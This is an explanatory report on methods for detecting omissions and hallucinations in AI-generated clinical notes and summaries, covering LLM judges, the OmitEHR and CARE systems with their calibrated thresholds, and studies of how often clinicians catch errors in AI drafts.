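With the threshold lowered to flag only scores below 8, the single call detected 32.2% of the verified omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. That result is probably optimistic, because the team chose the threshold using the same notes. At the original threshold, the single call flagged between 30% and 71% of the notes without verified errors, depending on which scribe product wrote them. A clinic would have to set the threshold using its own notes, as the next section explains.

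The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45, a comparison of the wording indicated that it had identified the fact the audit found missing.

Changing the judge model affected the results more than any rewording of the prompt had. With one of the ordinary prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 19% to 21% of omissions in the main test, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 4%. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content, with a paired score of 0.96 against 0.68 for omissions. But its omission detection was usable, and it needed only a single call and no list of facts. When software flagged every score below 10, the same prompt detected 44.9% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. On the 1,000 notes above, that would be about 90 correct flags and 77 false ones.

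The improvement with Gemini 3.1 Pro weakens the claim that ordinary judges can't detect omissions. That claim holds mainly for the GPT model with its reasoning off. Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so the improvement could come from the model, the reasoning or both. The pipeline still did better than the ordinary prompt with Gemini, but by a smaller margin. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions and the ordinary prompt detected 16.5%.

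### OmitEHR: learning what matters from past summaries

A model can check the 40 or so facts in a consultation one by one, but a hospital record is much longer, and most of it doesn't belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 hospital admissions with about 580 sentences of notes each. It uses summaries that doctors had already written, rather than a language model's judgment, to determine which sentences matter.

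Their system trains a separate checker and leaves the model that writes the summaries unchanged:

1. GPT-5-mini compared every sentence in the notes with the hospital course that a doctor had written. The doctor's text directly stated 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%.
2. The researchers used these labels to train a small model to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences a doctor's summary would reflect.
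3. When a language model drafts a new summary, the small model ranks all the sentences in the record, and software keeps the top 100.
4. A larger model checks whether the draft covers each of the 100. The sentences it doesn't cover become candidate omissions, with the highest-ranked first.

To test the system, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions. They compared OmitEHR with a version in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system for each admission, in a blinded review:

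| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| Candidates that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Average per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Summaries with an omission that both clinicians confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

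OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked candidates. At least one clinician confirmed 48% of its top-ranked candidates, compared with 52% for the other system.

The most common reason clinicians rejected one of OmitEHR's candidates was that the information was not important enough. The clinicians disagreed with each other about 70 of the 250.

The review probably overstates how many of the omissions were real. A language model wrote a short explanation for each candidate, which may have made the candidates more persuasive. The researchers also included no deliberately unimportant candidates, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have accepted one. The comparison between the two systems is more reliable, because both had the same advantages. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might have judged importance better.

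Other evidence on whether past summaries are the better guide to importance is mixed. The researchers measured how often each system ranked a sentence that belonged in the summary above one that did not. OmitEHR did slightly better than GPT-5-mini's importance scores when GPT-5-mini's own labels were the standard (0.83 vs. 0.81). GPT-5-mini did slightly better on 300 sentences labeled by clinicians (0.86 vs. 0.82), but that difference could be due to chance. OmitEHR had a clearer lead when only directly stated sentences counted as belonging in the summary.

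The cost advantage is clearer. Checking a summary with OmitEHR took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which model compared the sentences with the draft. Having a language model judge every sentence cost about six times as much. The language model's cost also stays roughly the same for longer records, because the model never checks more than 100 sentences. Labelling the 5,000 past admissions cost a further $678, but a hospital would only have to do that once.

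The limit of 100 means that OmitEHR can't find every omission. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences that the doctor's summary reflected. Records repeat information, so the share of distinct facts may be higher. The study did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because doing so would have required the clinicians to read each record in full.

OmitEHR also gives a doctor a list to review rather than a yes-or-no flag. It produced an average of 25 candidate omissions for each of the 25 test summaries. Both clinicians rejected more than four of the top ten on average.

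Finally, the system learns doctors' habits, including bad ones. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention a patient's living situation in their summaries, the model will rank it low even when it matters for discharge. The system also can't find information that was never in the notes, which Dua and colleagues found can be a large part of a discharge summary.

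## Calibrated warnings for the clinician who reviews the text

A check that scores a note needs a threshold for raising a flag. A threshold that works on one set of notes may fail on another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that this happened in the move from test notes to real ones.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set thresholds so that missed errors stay below a chosen rate. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University with one at Google DeepMind, built a layer that works with any summarising model and does not change its draft. The layer flags sentences in the summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that seem important but may be missing from the summary. The clinician decides what to change.

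### Labels, scores and thresholds

CARE works in three stages:

1. **Labelling.** GPT-5 goes through a set of past documents and labels each summary sentence as supported or unsupported. It also labels each source sentence as important or not, using a summary written by a person as a guide, and as covered by the draft or not. An omission is a source sentence that is important and not covered.
2. **Scoring.** A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates every sentence five times without seeing the human summary. For support, each rating counts as 1 (supported), 0.5 (partly supported) or 0 (unsupported), and the score is the average. Importance and coverage scores work the same way.
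3. **Calibration.** Software compares the scores with the labels and finds thresholds that would have missed few enough errors.

For a new document, GPT-5-mini scores the sentences and software applies the thresholds. Rating one sentence at a time avoids the open question "Is anything missing?", which judges answer poorly.

One test document is a visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure, who had become breathless while playing tennis. The threshold for support was 0.70. These are four of the 33 sentences in the summary, shortened:

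| Summary sentence | Support score | GPT-5's label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart: regular rhythm, no murmur | 1.00 | Supported | No |
| Add carvedilol to help control blood pressure | 0.50 | Supported | Yes |
| Monitor blood pressure and report changes | 0.10 | Unsupported | Yes |
| Schedule a follow-up appointment | 0.00 | Supported | Yes |

CARE flagged six sentences, including the only two that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. It also flagged six of the 38 turns in the conversation, and these contained both of the omitted facts. One was that the patient had no vision problems after cataract surgery.

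The flag on the follow-up appointment counts as a false alarm because GPT-5 accepted the appointment, but GPT-5-mini rejected it all five times. GPT-5 may have been wrong, in which case the flag was correct.

### The rule for hallucinations

CARE flags a summary sentence if its support score is at or below the threshold, so a higher threshold flags more sentences and misses fewer hallucinations. A document counts as a miss if it contains even one unflagged hallucination. The software chooses the smallest threshold that satisfies this rule, where *n* is the number of calibration documents:

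*n/(n + 1) × observed miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target*

With 150 documents and a target of 15%, at most 21 may be misses:

| Misses among 150 documents | Left side of the rule | Within the target |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 22/151 = 14.6% | Yes |
| 22 | 23/151 = 15.2% | No |

Twenty-two misses would be only 14.7% of 150, but the rule still rejects that number because it counts the next patient's document as a miss in advance.

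Statisticians call this method conformal risk control. If the new document comes from the same population as the other 150, it is equally likely to be any of the 151. So if no more than 22 of the 151 are misses, the chance that the new one is a miss is at most 22 in 151.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so poor scores lead to more flags instead of more misses. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B on two of their datasets, the calibrated threshold flagged every sentence of every summary, which meets the target but doesn't help the clinician.

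### Why omissions need two thresholds

A source sentence needs a clinician's attention only if it is both important and missing from the summary. CARE therefore flags a sentence if its importance score and its non-coverage score (1 minus the coverage score) each reach a separate threshold. With a threshold for importance alone, the system would also flag important sentences that the summary already covers. For notes of clinic visits, this raised the share of the transcript flagged from 29.3% to 57.3%.

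The software has to set both thresholds together. Suppose an importance threshold hides 10% of omissions, which is within a 15% target. Adding a coverage threshold that hides a fifth of the remaining 90% would hide another 18%, for a total of 28%. When the researchers added a coverage threshold without recalibrating, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the target on all five of their datasets.

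CARE allows 21 values for each threshold, or 441 pairs. It tests the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the one that surfaces everything and moving towards stricter ones. A pair passes the statistical test if the calibration documents give 95% confidence that the average share of omissions missed is at most 15%. CARE stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that surfaces the fewest sentences. Fixing the order in advance prevents it from trying hundreds of pairs and keeping one that passed by luck.

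This test needs at least 19 documents. The hardest case to rule out is that 15% of documents lose all their omissions and the rest lose none. The chance of seeing no such document among *n* is 0.85 to the power *n*, which is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19. With 18 or fewer, even a sample with no lost omissions isn't enough for 95% confidence, so CARE surfaces the entire source. The hallucination rule, which has a weaker guarantee, needs only six documents.

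Nineteen calibration documents is a bare minimum. CARE surfaced an average of 34 sentences per visit transcript when calibrated on 25 documents and about 17 when calibrated on 75.

### What the guarantee covers

CARE makes a separate promise for each kind of error:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What stays at or below the target | The chance that a document has an unflagged hallucination | The average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to surface |
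| How firmly | On average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn | For at least 95% of those calibration sets |

Both guarantees apply on average across documents like those used for calibration, not to each patient or group of patients. For example, if 10% of consultations involve an interpreter, CARE could miss 60% of omissions in those and 10% in the rest and still average 15%.

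CARE can also meet its omission target and still miss something in most long documents. In tests on discharge summaries, it missed an average of 9.1% of omissions, but 94% of the documents had at least one that it missed. The target counts every omission equally, so a missed allergy weighs no more than a missed detail about diet. The method can give more weight to dangerous omissions, but the researchers had no clinically validated weights to use.

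The guarantees no longer apply if the documents differ from those used for calibration. When the researchers calibrated on the shorter discharge records and tested on the longer ones, 17.5% of the summaries had an unflagged hallucination. Omission thresholds transferred better. In 19 of 20 trials, thresholds set on one dataset stayed within the target on another, mainly because the stricter test had left a wide margin.

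### Results on five kinds of document

Bedi and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write summaries for five datasets. They divided each dataset at random into calibration and test documents 100 times and averaged the results. The target was 15% for both kinds of error:

| Task | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions missed | Source sentences surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
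| Visit notes from transcripts | 12.2% | 3.7 (14%) | 5.7% | 15 (29%) |
| Hospital courses | 12.5% | 2.3 (14%) | 10.4% | 71 (62%) |
| Conclusions of chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 1.2 (24%) | 2.0% | 2 (26%) |
| Discharge summaries | 12.8% | 8.1 (23%) | 9.1% | 236 (66%) |
| Abstracts of biomedical articles | 6.8% | 1.0 (8%) | 7.4% | 122 (72%) |

Average misses stayed within the target on every task. The hallucination flags were few enough to be practical, at one to eight per summary. The published rates imply that about a fifth to a half of these flags were correct.

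Finding omissions took much more reading. On the three tasks with long sources, CARE surfaced 62% to 72% of the source sentences. To review a discharge summary, a clinician would have to read 236 of about 359 source sentences, which is little better than reading the whole record. Hiding duplicates would help somewhat, since about 19% of the surfaced sentences repeated something CARE had already surfaced because hospital staff copy text from note to note.

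The main cause is that the scores do not separate omissions from other sentences well enough. On hospital courses, the threshold for non-coverage was so low that a sentence reached it if just one of five ratings was "partly covered". In the 16 hospital records that clinicians annotated, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of the source sentences as omissions. If those records are typical, only about a fifth of the surfaced sentences were real omissions. OmitEHR gives the clinician a much shorter list of about 25 candidates per summary, but it sets no limit on how many omissions it misses.

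The results for hallucinations depend heavily on which model writes the summary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the visit notes and hospital courses, CARE still met its target, but only by flagging 37% to 62% of the sentences, compared with about 14% for Llama. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the source only partly supports. A hospital with a newer model can't count on the low numbers in the table.

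Two simpler approaches had worse drawbacks. When the researchers used detectors with a standard threshold of 0.5, between 15.8% and 19.6% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination in five of seven tests. Withholding any summary that looked unreliable can meet the same target, but it rejected 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without a hallucination.

Summarising and scoring a document cost about 3 cents for a visit note and 87 cents for a discharge summary.

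### Whether clinicians agree with the labels

The guarantee applies to errors as GPT-5 labelled them, so a hallucination GPT-5 overlooked doesn't count as a miss. A 15% target would therefore mean something very different under the strictest standard in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues than under the most lenient.

Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. The scores below combine precision and recall for the sentences marked as errors, and 1 is perfect agreement:

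| Sentences marked as errors | GPT-5 and the clinicians | The two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions, hospital courses | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Omissions, visit notes | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hallucinations, hospital courses | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hallucinations, visit notes | 0.56 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about omissions nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It was weaker on hallucinations in visit notes, where it found only 48% of the sentences the clinicians marked.

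The researchers then applied CARE's thresholds to these documents and counted errors by the clinicians' labels. CARE flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians had labeled as hallucinated (73 of 83, counting each clinician's labels separately). In visit notes, it missed an average of 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the target. Both averages are rough because there were only 15 visit notes.

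A more serious risk is that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same company, may miss the same errors. GPT-5 missed 19 hallucinated sentences in the visit notes, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of them a perfect support score. When the researchers simulated labelling errors concentrated in sentences that GPT-5-mini accepted, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 12.8% to 27.1%.

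A hospital can avoid this problem by calibrating on its own clinicians' labels, but the labeling takes a lot of work. Each clinician had about 3,500 sentences to label in the 46 documents, and the researchers found that 50 to 100 calibration documents were needed to bring the omission workload close to its lowest level.

### Testing the warnings on three clinicians

Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper each reviewed 25 visit notes and hospital courses. CARE's warnings appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. In every review, the clinician highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

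Without warnings, clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With warnings, the paper reports coverage of 79.0%, but this counts an omission as soon as CARE surfaces it, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%. The reported figures imply this breakdown for the reviews with warnings:

| Who found the omission | Share of omissions |
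|---|---|
| Both the clinician and CARE | 38.0% |
| The clinician only | 22.3% |
| CARE only | 18.7% |
| Neither | 21.0% |

The first three rows add up to 79.0%, and the first two to 60.3%. A system that showed every sentence in the source would score 100% on the three-row measure without helping anyone. The rise from 50.4% to 60.3% better reflects what clinicians noticed. It could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided test for improvement), although all three clinicians did better with the warnings.

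The edited summaries show no clear benefit from the warnings. In the 70 summaries that GPT-5 relabelled, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without warnings. Clinicians corrected 56% of hallucinated sentences in reviews with warnings and 47% in those without. But the flags probably did not cause this difference, because in the reviews with warnings, clinicians corrected 51% of the hallucinated sentences that CARE had flagged and 58% of those it had not.

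One possible reason is that many warnings seemed unhelpful. CARE showed the clinicians about 25 source sentences per review, and GPT-5 had labelled only 17.7% of them as omissions. The clinicians highlighted 52.2% of them as important and missing, either because their idea of an omission was broader than GPT-5's or because the warnings influenced what they highlighted. One clinician also said they rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the warnings.

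Clinicians took just over 11 minutes per review with or without warnings. The study used an earlier version of CARE, and the current one might do better or worse.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The clinicians in that study knew they were looking for omissions and still missed about half of them without help. Physicians doing an ordinary task may miss more. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the physicians left an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one corrected all four.

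Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are catching errors. This was a simulation with only four errors, so the two-thirds figure is not a general miss rate. Errors may also be rarer in real drafts than the four in 18 here, which could make reviewers less watchful.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Human review may catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, because they usually read smoothly, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd. The paper also notes that omissions may be especially hard for human readers to spot.

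There is little evidence from live use. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that safe use depends on whether clinicians are good at reviewing notes and whether they actually review them, and that published studies measure neither. Records of edits, such as those from Davis, are only a partial substitute, because a clinician who reads a good note carefully and one who doesn't read it may both leave it unchanged.

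Clinicians are likely to review drafts less attentively as the drafts improve. A 2026 commentary in Medical Economics quotes a warning from Australia's national commission on healthcare safety about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* adds that clinicians often lack the time and training to act as fact-checkers.

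Careful review can also take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians that measured how closely AI drafts matched what physicians would write. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Differences in wording are an indirect measure of time, though, since a physician may accept a reply they would have phrased differently.

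The value of a warning therefore depends on what the reviewer does with it. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors and physicians correct a third of them, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, leaving about 33. If a check flagged 88% of the errors, and physicians corrected three quarters of the flagged ones and a third of the rest, about 15 would remain. But if they corrected flagged errors no more often than unflagged ones, as clinicians did with hallucinations in the CARE study, about 33 would still remain.
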